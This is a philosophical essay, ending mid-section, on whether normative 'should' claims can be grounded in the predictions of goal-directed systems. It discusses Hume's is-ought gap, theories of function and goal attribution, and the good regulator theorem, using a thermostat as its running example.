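# Grounding Normativity in the Predictions of Goal-Directed Systems

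## The question and the basic notions

Normative statements are about what ought to happen, what is correct, and what counts as success or failure. Philosophers have long asked what, if anything, makes them true. One family of answers appeals to predictions, either those that a system with goals makes about the world or those that an observer could make about the system. Philosophers of language and of action have developed versions of this idea, and so have researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what makes something an agent with goals.

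Suppose a household thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room has cooled to 14 °C, and the heater stays off. An engineer could give a complete physical description of what happened: the metal strip inside the thermostat bent as the air cooled and met a corroded contact, so no current flowed. The statement "The thermostat should have switched the heater on" also seems true, but it isn't part of that description, and no further measurement of the strip or the contact would establish it. What makes the statement true?

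A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour people can aptly describe as tending towards some outcome, its goal, across varied circumstances. A working thermostat qualifies because it brings the room back to about 20 °C both after a frosty night and after an hour with the window open. An end is the outcome by which someone judges an action, and it need not be the system's goal. For example, a householder short of money may judge the thermostat's switching by the fuel bill.

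A norm, or standard, is anything by which a state or an action can count as correct or incorrect. Here the norm is the setting on the dial, though it is disputed whether the designer, the householder or the device's own behaviour makes it one. *Defining Normativity* (Finlay 2019) traces the word "norm" back to yardsticks and builders' squares, objects used for comparison with other things. A shopping list is a norm in this sense. Philosophers call this kind of normativity "formal", and many distinguish it from a "robust" kind that they consider the real subject of ethics. The dial setting is a formal norm, and a theory that accounts for it may leave open whether anybody has reason to care about a room at 20 °C.

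A model is a structure that a person or system can use to predict features of something else. For example, a table of how fast the room loses heat at each outdoor temperature is a model of the room. A prediction is a claim, or an internal state that works like one, about what will happen or what would happen under some condition. One example is the claim that the room will reach 20 °C within forty minutes after the heater starts.

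### From "is" to "ought"

The classic obstacle comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume observed that writers on morality start with statements joined by "is" and then switch without notice to statements joined by "ought". The new word expresses a new relation, and Hume found it seemingly "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce it from the old ones. The same problem arises with the thermostat. Nobody can deduce that the heater should be on from "the dial stands at 20", "the room is at 14" and "the heater is off". The argument needs a bridging premise, such as "a thermostat should switch the heater on whenever the room is colder than the setting", and that premise already contains a "should".

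According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading takes Hume's passage to state a general law of logic, while on rival readings it makes only the narrower point that people cannot discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feeling. The entry adds that Hume never says outright whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason. So citing Hume does not settle much about the "should" of means and ends.

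In *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, Singer (2015) distinguishes two versions of the gap. On the epistemic version, nobody can properly infer an "ought" from premises that contain only "is". On the metaphysical version, the non-normative facts do not fix the normative ones, so a creator who had settled every non-normative truth would still have to settle the normative ones. The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the epistemic version is false in its simplest form. He gave a valid but useless inference from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England to the conclusion that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

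Singer restricts the gap to conclusions that have normative implications for the possibilities the premises describe. Prior's conclusion has normative implications for New Zealanders only in worlds where the English do not drink tea, and the premise excludes those worlds. With this restriction, the gap can be proved. Let the content of a sentence be a set of pairs ⟨w, n⟩, where w is a possible world and n a complete normative standard. A sentence is non-normative if, for each w, its set contains either every pair with that w or none, so that it excludes no standard in any world it allows. If a conclusion follows from non-normative premises that can be true together, every pair that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. Adding the conclusion to the premises therefore removes no pairs and excludes no standard in the worlds they allow, so a reasoner who was undecided between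 two standards remains undecided.

The proof treats the standard as something over and above the non-normative description of the world, and someone who wants to define "should" through predictions will object to this. If the definition is right, the truth of "relative to the end of a room at 20 °C, the heater should be on" depends on w alone. It follows from facts about heaters and rooms, so it counts as non-normative under the theorem. Allan Gibbard, the philosopher whose semantics Singer borrows, accepts that hypothetical "oughts" commonly follow from descriptive premises. The theorem doesn't settle whether the definition changes the subject, as a critic can argue, or captures all that people ever meant by this "should", as a defender can reply.

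One can also accept the epistemic gap and deny the metaphysical one. For example, a person who knows that a glass holds H₂O may be unable to deduce by logic alone that it holds water, even though holding water is nothing more than holding H₂O.

### What grounding requires

The phrase "all there is to" describes the relation philosophers call grounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) introduces it with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The employer's payroll deductions caused the strike, but the drivers' being on strike consists in their picketing, together with facts about who employs them. Similarly, the corroded contact caused the cold room, but it does not explain why a cold room counts as a failure. Grounding normative facts means explaining what makes them true by citing facts stated without normative terms.

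In *Metaphysical Dependence*, Rosen (2010) pictures a tree with the fact to be explained at the top and, below each fact, the facts in virtue of which it holds. Naturalism is then the thesis that every path down every such tree reaches a point below which there are no normative or intentional facts. An intentional fact is one that involves something's being about something else, as a belief is. "The heater should have come on because the tenant was entitled to a warm room" moves one step down the tree but still cites a normative fact, the tenant's entitlement. "Because an observer would have predicted it" doesn't reach the required point either, since a prediction is about something.

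Rosen also holds that if one fact helps to ground another, the second does not help to ground the first. Anyone who grounds norms in predictions must therefore explain what a prediction is without using those norms. Rosen concedes that nobody can define grounding in more basic terms, and asks philosophers to accept it as primitive, as most do with necessity.

### Four uses of "should"

English uses one word for several things, and the thermostat can illustrate them all.

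| Use | Example | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | The landlord should not leave the tenant in the cold. | The landlord has done wrong. |
| Instrumental | To have the room warm by eight, you should turn the dial up now. | You have passed up the means to a warm room. |
| Functional | The thermostat should close the circuit when the room is cold. | The thermostat has malfunctioned. |
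| Predictive | The room should be warm by now. | The speaker's expectation was wrong. |

An instrumental "should" holds relative to an end, whether or not the end is good. Kant called such claims hypothetical imperatives of skill, and Finlay interprets them as claims about what has to happen for some outcome to occur. A functional "should" concerns what a thing is for, and it can conflict with the moral "should". Ramana Kumar, Steve Petersen and John Wentworth discuss an example in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. The spike protein of the COVID-19 virus presumably has a function that involves getting into cells, so in the functional sense it should get in. In the moral sense, Wentworth says, the virus should just die out. A commenter on the dialogue proposed separate names for an engineer's, a strategist's and a preacher's "should", where the strategist's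 "should" predicts how a system will behave.

The predictive use differs from the others because nothing has fallen short of a standard when the expected thing does not happen. A forecaster who says that the storm should arrive by noon does not fault the storm if it turns out to sea. "The train should be here by now" is harder to classify. A passenger may mean only that the train has probably arrived, or that it is failing to keep to its timetable, and often means both. Finlay distinguishes the epistemic use of "ought" from the normative one, but also defends a theory on which a normative "ought" is fundamentally a claim about probability given an end. If that theory is right, the last row of the table is much closer to the second than it looks.

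### Whose prediction?

A prediction made by a system is different from a prediction made about it. A newer thermostat may record how fast the room warms, calculate at 6:20 that heating will take forty minutes, and start the heater so that the room is warm by seven. In that case the system makes the prediction. An old thermostat with a metal strip makes no predictions. A householder can still predict, equally well for either thermostat, that the heater will come on whenever the room drops below 20 °C, without knowing how the thermostat works.

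Observers' predictions can support talk of functions. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Petersen sketches how the philosopher Daniel Dennett might answer the question of when the first proto-wings became wings for gliding. On this view, there was no deep fact about exactly when this happened, but an observer makes more "predictive headway" by treating the wings as evidence that the creature might glide than as evidence that it needs to fit into small spaces. This does not require the wings, or even the creature, to predict anything.

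The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the boiler breaks, the newer thermostat may register this and correctly forecast that the room will stay at 14 °C, even though its goal is unmet. Similarly, an observer who has seen the corroded contact in the old thermostat may correctly predict that the heater will stay off, even though it should come on. So "the thermostat should do X" cannot simply mean that a well-informed observer would predict X, because the better informed the observer, the less of the thermostat's behavior would count as failure. A theory based on observers' predictions has to specify which predictions count. They might be predictions by someone who knows the design but not the damage, or predictions about what happens given that the room ends up warm. A theory based on the system's own predictions has a different difficulty, because the old thermostat makes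 no predictions but still seems to have something it should do.

### Three separable claims

Three claims are easily confused: that achieving goals requires predictive models, that philosophers can define normative notions in terms of predictions, and that such definitions allow for failure.

The claim about models could be true even if the claim about definitions is false, because a necessary condition for something need not be what makes it so. Truck drivers must breathe in order to strike, but they are not on strike in virtue of breathing. Similarly, suppose someone proved that any device able to hold a room within one degree of 20 °C in all weather must contain a model of the room's heat loss. The proof would assume that staying within that band is the criterion of success. The result would show what successful devices contain, but not why that band counts as success. A device built to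 keep the room as far from 20 °C as possible might need the same model. Since one model can serve two opposite standards, it cannot by itself be what makes either of them hold.

Even if the old thermostat contains no predictive model, an observer's predictions might still define what it should do. Evidence that capable agents need models is therefore at best weak evidence for a theory of "ought".

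Any such theory must satisfy the claim about failure, because a standard that nothing could violate is not a standard. In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains this by contrasting two kinds of principle. If fruit falls faster than a formulation of the law of gravity allows, the formulation is false. But if a driver in America keeps to the left, the driver has broken traffic law, and the law still stands. The sentence "This thermostat switches on below 20 °C" can be read either way. If the thermostat stays off below 20 °C, the sentence is false as a description, but as a norm it still holds and the thermostat is at fault. Like a formulation of the law of gravity, a prediction is false when events depart from it. Anyone who builds norms out of predictions therefore has to explain how a mismatch can be the system's fault rather than the prediction's.

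Petersen illustrates the test with an example from a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton, which he warns he may be misremembering. In Windows solitaire, a card placed where the rules forbid it snaps back to where it was. Petersen suggests that because the player cannot make an illegal move, the player has no rule to follow or break, and that in a way the whole point of normativity is that nothing enforces it. Railton (1999) makes a similar point in *Normative force and normative freedom*, writing that proper respect for a norm "must not be coerced, automatic, or trivially guaranteed by definition". DeLeon (2013) draws the same contrast in *Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games*, arguing that the rules of computer games and those of traditional games differ in kind. DeLeon starts with the example of a maze of tape on the ground, whose runner can step over the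 lines but is not allowed to.

The solitaire program removes only the rule about legal moves. A player can still play badly and lose, and a bug can let a forbidden move through, which is a failure by the standard of the rules the programmers meant to build in. Railton's phrase about triviality also applies to definitions. If someone defines what a thermostat should do as whatever its physical state leads it to do, the definition itself rules out failure, much as the program rules out an illegal move by snapping the card back.

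Philosophers disagree about how much the test demands. Fix sets out several readings that Douglas Lavin distinguished. On the most demanding reading, a principle is a norm for an agent only if that agent itself can make a practical error that does not merely derive from a false belief. The Kantian Christine Korsgaard has written that a rational being must be able to disobey. Lavin objects that the demanding reading rules out a perfectly rational agent, one who always acts correctly, and he prefers a weaker reading that requires only that some possible agent could go wrong. Fix thinks that error is the imperfect exercise of a capacity, as when someone adding 36 and 18 arrives at 2, and that both readings mistake it for a kind of activity. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a Michigan dissertation, accepts a fallibility constraint in ethics but denies that Wittgenstein's considerations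 about rules can justify it. It bases the constraint instead on attitudes such as resentment, which P. F. Strawson made central to moral responsibility.

Considerations about resentment don't help much with thermostats, and Lavin's weaker reading seems the sensible one for them. A thermostat so well made that it never leaves a room cold still meets a standard, because a worse one could miss it. A definition has a problem only if it makes the standard impossible for any thermostat to miss.

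## Where a system's standard of success comes from

Any account that derives "ought" from a goal needs a fact about which goal the system has. The thermostat's goal could be, for example, to keep the room at 20 °C, to save fuel or to stay off. If the heater stays off in a cold room, the thermostat fails by the first standard and succeeds by the other two. A proof about what successful devices contain can assume a standard of success, but an account that grounds norms can't, because a stipulated goal's authority comes from the person who stipulated it.

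Some researchers in agent foundations hope to discover goals instead. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023) describes the most ambitious version of this hope, which is to identify a system's goals from a description that doesn't mention agents, such as a squirrel's goals from a cellular model of the squirrel. Whether this is possible depends on what makes it true that a system has a goal.

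### The goal that predicts best

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. An observer can take the physical stance and use the laws of physics, or take the design stance and use how the system is built to operate. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For example, a householder can predict that the thermostat will turn on the heating by treating it as wanting the room at 20 °C and believing that the room is at 14 °C. On Dennett's view, a system has whatever goals we can attribute to it to predict its behavior well, and there is no deeper fact about what its goals are.

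MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer with no hypothesis gives each direction a probability of one half, and the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens is ln 0.5, or −0.69. An observer who treats the mouse as a somewhat unreliable cheese-seeker scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. For a single choice among *n* options, the general formula is

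G = max E[log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is the option it takes, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The maximum runs over hypotheses *p* on which the system pursues the goal at some level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to build in further assumptions.

Because the hypotheses cover every level of competence, a system can sometimes fail and still count as pursuing a goal. The 80% mouse counts as seeking cheese, and its other moves count as mistakes. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The measure captures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident, but it doesn't determine whether getting the cheese is a success or a failure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to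 behaviour that does worse than chance, though they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

A harder problem is that many goals predict the same behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse going after a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Nobody needs to choose while things go well, but if the mouse reaches the cheese and can't eat it, the mouse has succeeded by one of these standards and failed by another. More experiments could rule out some of the candidates, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that one can always specify a goal more finely.

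In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show how permissive the intentional stance is without further restrictions. They call a system an "as-if agent" if its effects on its surroundings roughly match the decisions that a stated theory of rationality recommends, given stated cognitive parameters. The term leaves open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. In their formal version, the observer imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces a signal of success or no success that the system can't see. The observer may attribute this environment to the system if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success in it. The imagined environment represents both what the system "believes" and what it "wants", and may be nothing like the system's real surroundings.

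Every system passes this test for some environment. In an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does, all behaviour is optimal. For any deterministic system, there is even an environment in which only its actual behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it makes success impossible. An observer could therefore treat the corroded thermostat as convinced that switching on the heater would be a catastrophe, which would make its behaviour correct. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions are ever very useful, but acknowledge that their framework cannot rank them below better ones.

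McGregor and colleagues' framework makes it hard to establish what a system believes before asking what it wants. Suppose that nine times out of ten a system has already succeeded and is in situation X, where action A would bring a second success. The rest of the time it has not yet succeeded and is in situation Y, where it needs action B. Its sensors can't tell the two situations apart. Since only one success matters, the best policy is always B. An observer who inferred beliefs from actions alone might conclude that the system was certain of being in Y, when it is usually in X. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that the update also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, so the attributed beliefs depend on the attributed goal.

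*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that predicting a system through the intentional stance is different from finding the mechanism that makes it act. Dennett can accept this, since the stance was never meant to reveal mechanisms. The difficulty is greater for someone who wants to ground norms, because the stance depends on an observer who has their own beliefs and purposes. One response is to replace the observer with a measure of how short a description can be.

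### The shortest description

In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, Petersen imagines spending decades collecting driftwood from around the world until the pieces fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Petersen thinks the pieces are supposed to fit together only in the sense that the collector intended them to. Wentworth replies that the pile itself has this function, although the same pieces scattered among the world's driftwood would not. Wentworth gives the same answer if the pile washes ashore by chance, because it still has the features that people recognise in things someone has optimised. As the pieces drift apart, the pile looks more like ordinary driftwood and the case for a function weakens.

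Wentworth's criterion concerns computer programs that generate a description of the thing. Sometimes the shortest such program has the form

argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)

which means "choose the x that does best on the objective, within these constraints". If a program of this form needs far fewer bits than any other, the thing is well modelled as optimised for that objective. Bits correspond to probabilities here. An ideal code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome of probability *p*, so a saving of 30 bits means that the outcome is about a billion times more probable on the hypothesis of optimisation.

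This criterion rules out the interpretation that a thermostat dreads switching on the heater. An objective such as "do exactly what this system does" has to contain a full description of the behaviour, so it doesn't make the description shorter. Wentworth's example of an objective that does is the one used to train a neural network to play Go. One can send the number of layers, their size and the training objective instead of every weight. The weights will still look quite random because training starts from random values, but no program can compress that remaining randomness.

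Petersen's doubt is that a rock is compressible too, even though it has no purpose. Its compressibility is part of what makes it stand out from its surroundings. Someone who knew the initial conditions and the laws of physics could compress the rock further, along with everything else in the universe. Wentworth answers by counting only how much an objective shortens a description given the background knowledge already available. Physicists can write the laws of motion as a kind of optimisation, the principle of least action, but that is already part of the background, so it gives the rock no purpose. The background doesn't include the initial conditions, so an objective can still shorten the description of the driftwood.

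This answer makes functions depend on what the observer knows. Petersen notes that a being that could calculate everything from physics would not need the shortcut, and presumably it would find no functions at all. Ramana welcomes the dependence, because once someone fixes a starting point, which patterns are real is an objective question. Petersen also wonders whether the criterion captures the "supposed to", since modelling a heart as the product of optimisation for pumping is different from saying that it should pump.

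The result also depends on which data we compress. The shortest description of the corroded thermostat's behaviour is "always off", which involves no goal. But a description of its parts (a dial, a temperature-sensitive strip and contacts wired to a heater) is probably much shorter if it mentions the goal of switching the heater on in the cold. So the thermostat can count as failing under this criterion only if the data include its construction.

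### What selection favoured

On the theory of selected-effect functions, a trait's function consists of the effects that explain why natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals inherited hearts. Petersen's example in the dialogue is a frog that snaps its tongue at passing debris. The mechanism is still for catching flies, because selection favoured it for catching them. Being inherited is not enough to give something a function, since organisms also inherit stretches of DNA that do nothing. Artefacts can get their functions from selection indirectly. A thermostat is for heating rooms because people made it for that, and selection produced the people.

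The theory allows for failure and does not depend on anyone's stance, since a frog's ancestors either survived by catching flies or didn't, regardless of what anyone finds it useful to assume. The theory grounds the standard of success in facts about causes and inheritance, without appealing to predictions.

The standard test case is the swamp duplicate. Molecules in a swamp happen to form an exact copy of a living person, who in the dialogue is Ramana. The duplicate's heart beats like the original's, but the duplicate has no ancestors, so selection never favoured anything its heart does. The theory implies that this heart has no function, and that nothing would be wrong with it if a valve began to leak. Many philosophers accept this result, though Petersen admits that it is "not a great bullet to bite". Ramana wants to know what about the heart gives it the function of pumping, and thinks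 the theory instead explains how something so unlikely came to exist.

One commenter on the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues argues that cases this improbable need no answer, at least for work on AI safety, but still dislikes resting everything on biological evolution, since no theorem shows that all agency must come from it. Improbability seems a weak defence here. The case doesn't have to be likely to show that the theory can treat two identical hearts in identical bodies differently because of ancestry, which a surgeon repairing the leaking valve would have no reason to ask about.

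### What keeps the system going

On organisational accounts, the standard comes from how the system works now. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the fact that living things, unlike rocks and tables, must continually use energy to maintain themselves. The liver, lungs and veins can keep going only if the heart pumps, and the heart depends on them in turn. They call this "dynamic presupposition", and it gives the heart its function. It also sets how fast the heart should pump, since the other organs need a certain flow of blood. The swamp duplicate's heart has a function from its first beat because the duplicate's liver already needs blood.

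A thermostat has no standard of its own, because nothing in it decays faster when the room is cold. Barandiaran and Rama write that when a machine fails to meet the goals its designers set, the failure typically has no consequences for the machine. On their view, the standard for what the thermostat should do comes from the people who use it.

Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour by starting with habits. A habit maintains itself because acting on it strengthens it, and a web of interdependent habits can have conditions for survival, much as a body does. Goals are intermediate steps that help to keep the web going. They can't simply be attractors, the states in which behaviour tends to end up, because then every outcome would count as a success and the main goal of any living thing would be to die.

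Barandiaran and Rama therefore require that the behaviour begin in relation to the goal and be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to other means. It must also end in a way that affects what the agent does next. An agent moves on after success, and after failure it either tries again in a way that takes account of the failure or gives up and turns to something else. They exclude endless blind repetition, giving the example of a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over.

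Barandiaran and Rama's case study is an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget found in infants of about eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. They take the mistake to be a lack of coordination between the reach and the goal of getting the toy. This assumes that the infant's goal is to get the toy rather than to repeat the familiar movement. The natural evidence for this assumption is how the infant behaves after finding A empty.

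A norm of self-maintenance can apply to a system without guiding its behavior. For example, intense radiation is bad for people even though they can't sense it. Barandiaran and Egbert (2014) therefore distinguish the processes that establish norms from those that lead an organism to follow them. They model a simple metabolism coupled to a mechanism for moving up chemical gradients. The metabolism determines which conditions are good for the system, but this doesn't settle whether the movement responds to those conditions or only happens to suit them.

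Simple physical systems can be used to test how much self-maintenance requires. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and colleagues study metal beads in a shallow dish of oil under a high voltage. The beads form branching trees that repair themselves when damaged and move towards sources of charge, so the trees seem to follow the norm of persisting. But this behaviour also tends to increase the rate at which the system produces entropy, and that tendency may fully explain it. If so, the tree's persistence is a by-product of the voltage that the experimenters supply, and they decide whether its collapse counts as a failure.

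Petersen thinks Terrence Deacon may have made good progress on this question. Deacon requires that the system itself hold back its tendency to run down. In his model, the "autogen", a set of molecules catalyse one another's formation and also produce material that assembles into a shell. The shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart, and if it breaks, the process can rebuild it. There are better grounds for saying that the autogen maintains itself than for saying that the bead trees do. But Deacon's account still yields only norms of endurance, which seem too narrow even for biology. A Pacific salmon, for example, dies after spawning, and its reproductive organs are not for keeping it alive.

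### Is agency frame-dependent?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no account can remove the observer's choices. They start from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition holds only relative to some prior commitment.

A system's boundary can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing. The source of action can be identified with a method for finding agents in causal models, but the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour. For example, a fixed rule that maps each input to an action responds to its inputs, but the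 rule itself never changes.

The condition about goals matters most here. Abel and colleagues argue that any system with inputs and outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. On this view, a broken thermostat that always outputs "20°" has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite research on inferring goals from behaviour, which shows that a reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. To separate meaningful goals from such trivial ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that agency is also relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

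The argument shows that attributing a goal requires choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say they are. A car's speed also depends on the choice of reference frame, but it is a matter of fact once someone has chosen the frame.

Dennett's idea of real patterns gives a reason to prefer some frames. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list of the data points, whether or not anyone finds it. Geometry Matters illustrates this with six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse that contain increasing amounts of noise. Each file is 65 KB uncompressed. The compressed sizes rise from 1 KB for the cleanest image to 65 KB for the noisiest. The noisiest image has no pattern left to exploit, so someone who sees a checkerboard in it is mistaken.

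The trivial goals fail this test. The zero reward function permits all behaviour equally, so it predicts nothing and scores 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Physics already predicts that the rock will roll downhill, so saying that the rock wants to do so adds nothing. Nor does it help to say that the broken thermostat aims at a constant output when we already know that its output is constant. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power.

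Two objections remain. Millhouse, in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), argues that the practice of data science does not support Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed versions of fine-grained behaviour. "The thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C" is short, but nobody could recover the motion of the metal strip from it. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and a modelling framework, so several interpretations can be equally valid. That seems right when rival goals predict equally well, as "this cheese" and "any cheese" may, but it does not support goals that predict nothing.

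Looking inside the system may not settle such ties. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace inside a system, because the tasks were small and artificial and only two kinds of classifier were tried. It does illustrate that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

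### How much is left to the observer

| What fixes the standard | What an observer still has to choose | Should the swamp duplicate's heart pump? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal that predicts best | Which goals to compare, and how finely to describe them | Yes, since the goal predicts it as well as any other heart |
| The shortest description | The background knowledge, the programming language and the data | Yes, since its structure is the same |
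| Selection history | Which trait and which lineage to ask about | No |
| Self-maintenance | Where the system ends, and what counts as its persisting | Yes, since the other organs need blood |

Selection history leaves the least to the observer, but it implies something implausible about the duplicate. Self-maintenance avoids that implication and leaves little choice for animals, though much more for the bead trees. On both theories, the thermostat gets a standard only from the people who made it or use it. The stance and the compression account can both apply to the thermostat directly, but what it should do then depends partly on the observer's background and choice of description.

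Of the four answers, only the intentional stance and the compression account ground the standard of success in prediction, and the compression account does so through the link between short descriptions and probabilities. If selection or self-maintenance fixes the goal, predictions can still determine which actions would serve it, but the standard exists before anyone makes a prediction.

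## Whether keeping something within bounds requires a model of it

A regulator is a system that keeps some quantity or state within set bounds, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The best-known answer to what a system must contain to stay within given bounds is the title of Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They concluded that the brain must model its environment to regulate for its owner's survival. They proved a much weaker claim than the title states. Later theorems come closer to the title's claim, but only by adding strong assumptions or changing what "model" means.

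### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a state *s* of the system to be regulated, a response *r* by the regulator, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. Suppose a heating controller has four heater settings and faces three equally likely kinds of weather. The table gives the resulting room temperature.

| Weather | Off | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 16 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C | 28 °C |
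| Cold | 12 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C | 24 °C |
| Freezing | 8 °C | 12 °C | 16 °C | 20 °C |

Conant and Ashby begin with a set of "good" outcomes that the regulator must bring about. For a hunter firing at a pheasant, these are the outcomes in which the shot hits the bird. For the proof, however, they switch to a different measure of success, the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and the best regulator makes it as low as possible. A controller that chooses low in mild weather, medium in cold weather and high in freezing weather always produces 20 °C, so its entropy is zero. But a controller that always chooses one setting lower also has zero entropy, because it produces 16 °C every time. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrows an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room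 to 350 °F (about 177 °C) and is therefore an excellent regulator by this measure.

Now suppose that in mild weather the controller chooses between low and medium by coin toss. The room is at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 24 °C with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the controller would do better to choose low every time. The same argument applies to any regulator that can produce different outcomes in the same state, so a regulator with the lowest possible entropy must produce a single outcome in each state.

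Such a regulator can still randomise between responses that have the same effect, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two identical burners to light. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. If we remove it, the response is a function of the state, *r* = *h*(*s*), which is all the theorem means by "being a model".

In the table, the function gives a different setting for each kind of weather, so anyone who sees the heater on medium can infer that it is cold outside. But a function can give the same response in every state. In a house so well insulated that the low setting produces 20 °C in any weather, the simplest of the best controllers always leaves the heater on low, and its setting carries no information about the weather. Harwood thinks it doesn't make sense to call such a regulator a model.

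The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state. As Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator that just copied the state it received would then count as a model of that state. Ordinary thermostats sense the room rather than the weather. Conant and Ashby consider this primitive regulation, because the regulator responds only after the temperature has gone wrong. They contrast it with a cow in a sudden stream of ice-cold air, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and warms the blood before its temperature falls. They say the theorem covers both. A commenter on Harwood's post says the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats, because a thermostat's response depends on an outcome that its earlier responses have affected. Harwood suggests dividing the loop into successive time steps.

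*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Both criticisms seem right.

Conant and Ashby also hoped that the theory of regulation would provide a standard for brains. They write that hydraulic engineers know what the heart ought to do and can measure its efficiency, and that we could now measure how efficiently a brain models. But the engineers' "ought" depends on the heart being for pumping. The standard for brains likewise depends on brains being for regulating, an assumption the theorem doesn't support.

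### A regulator that has to store a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. In the first, the regulator receives only evidence about the state instead of observing it directly, and it maximises expected utility, a numerical measure of how good the outcomes are, instead of minimising entropy. If two pieces of evidence give the same probabilities for the possible states, they pose the same decision problem, and a regulator without unnecessary variation responds to both in the same way. Its response therefore depends only on those probabilities. Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also held for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extended the entropy version to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

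This still doesn't show that the regulator works out any probabilities. A printed list that pairs each piece of evidence with a response would do equally well. To show that a regulator must contain a model, Wentworth makes the regulator wait between receiving the evidence and acting, and penalizes it for storing information.

Suppose a controller reads a barometer in the evening and stores something about the reading. In the morning, without access to the reading, it has to decide whether to drain the pipes before a possible frost. Burst pipes would cost £100. The cost of draining varies, and the controller learns it only in the morning. If the chance of frost is *p*, it should drain whenever that costs less than £100*p*. On a morning when draining costs £45, it should drain if the reading implied a 60% chance of frost, but not if it implied 30%. If the controller had stored the same thing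 for both readings, it would sometimes choose wrongly.

The general proof has the same two parts. If two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities, and the difference would matter for some later problem, an optimal regulator has to store something different for each. If they imply the same probabilities, storing something different would waste space. The stored information therefore corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the possible states given the evidence. This is a model in the ordinary sense, since someone who knew how it was encoded could read a forecast from it.

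Wentworth lists four conditions: the regulator decides optimally, it has to keep information until it decides, it stores as little as it can, and the later information can pose a wide enough range of problems. An old thermostat with a metal strip does not meet them all, since it responds to the present temperature and always faces the same problem. The range of later problems matters most, and variety also matters in theorems about agents with many goals.

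### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Control theorists have a more specific result, the internal model principle: a controller that cancels a disturbance exactly must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The simplest case is a constant disturbance.

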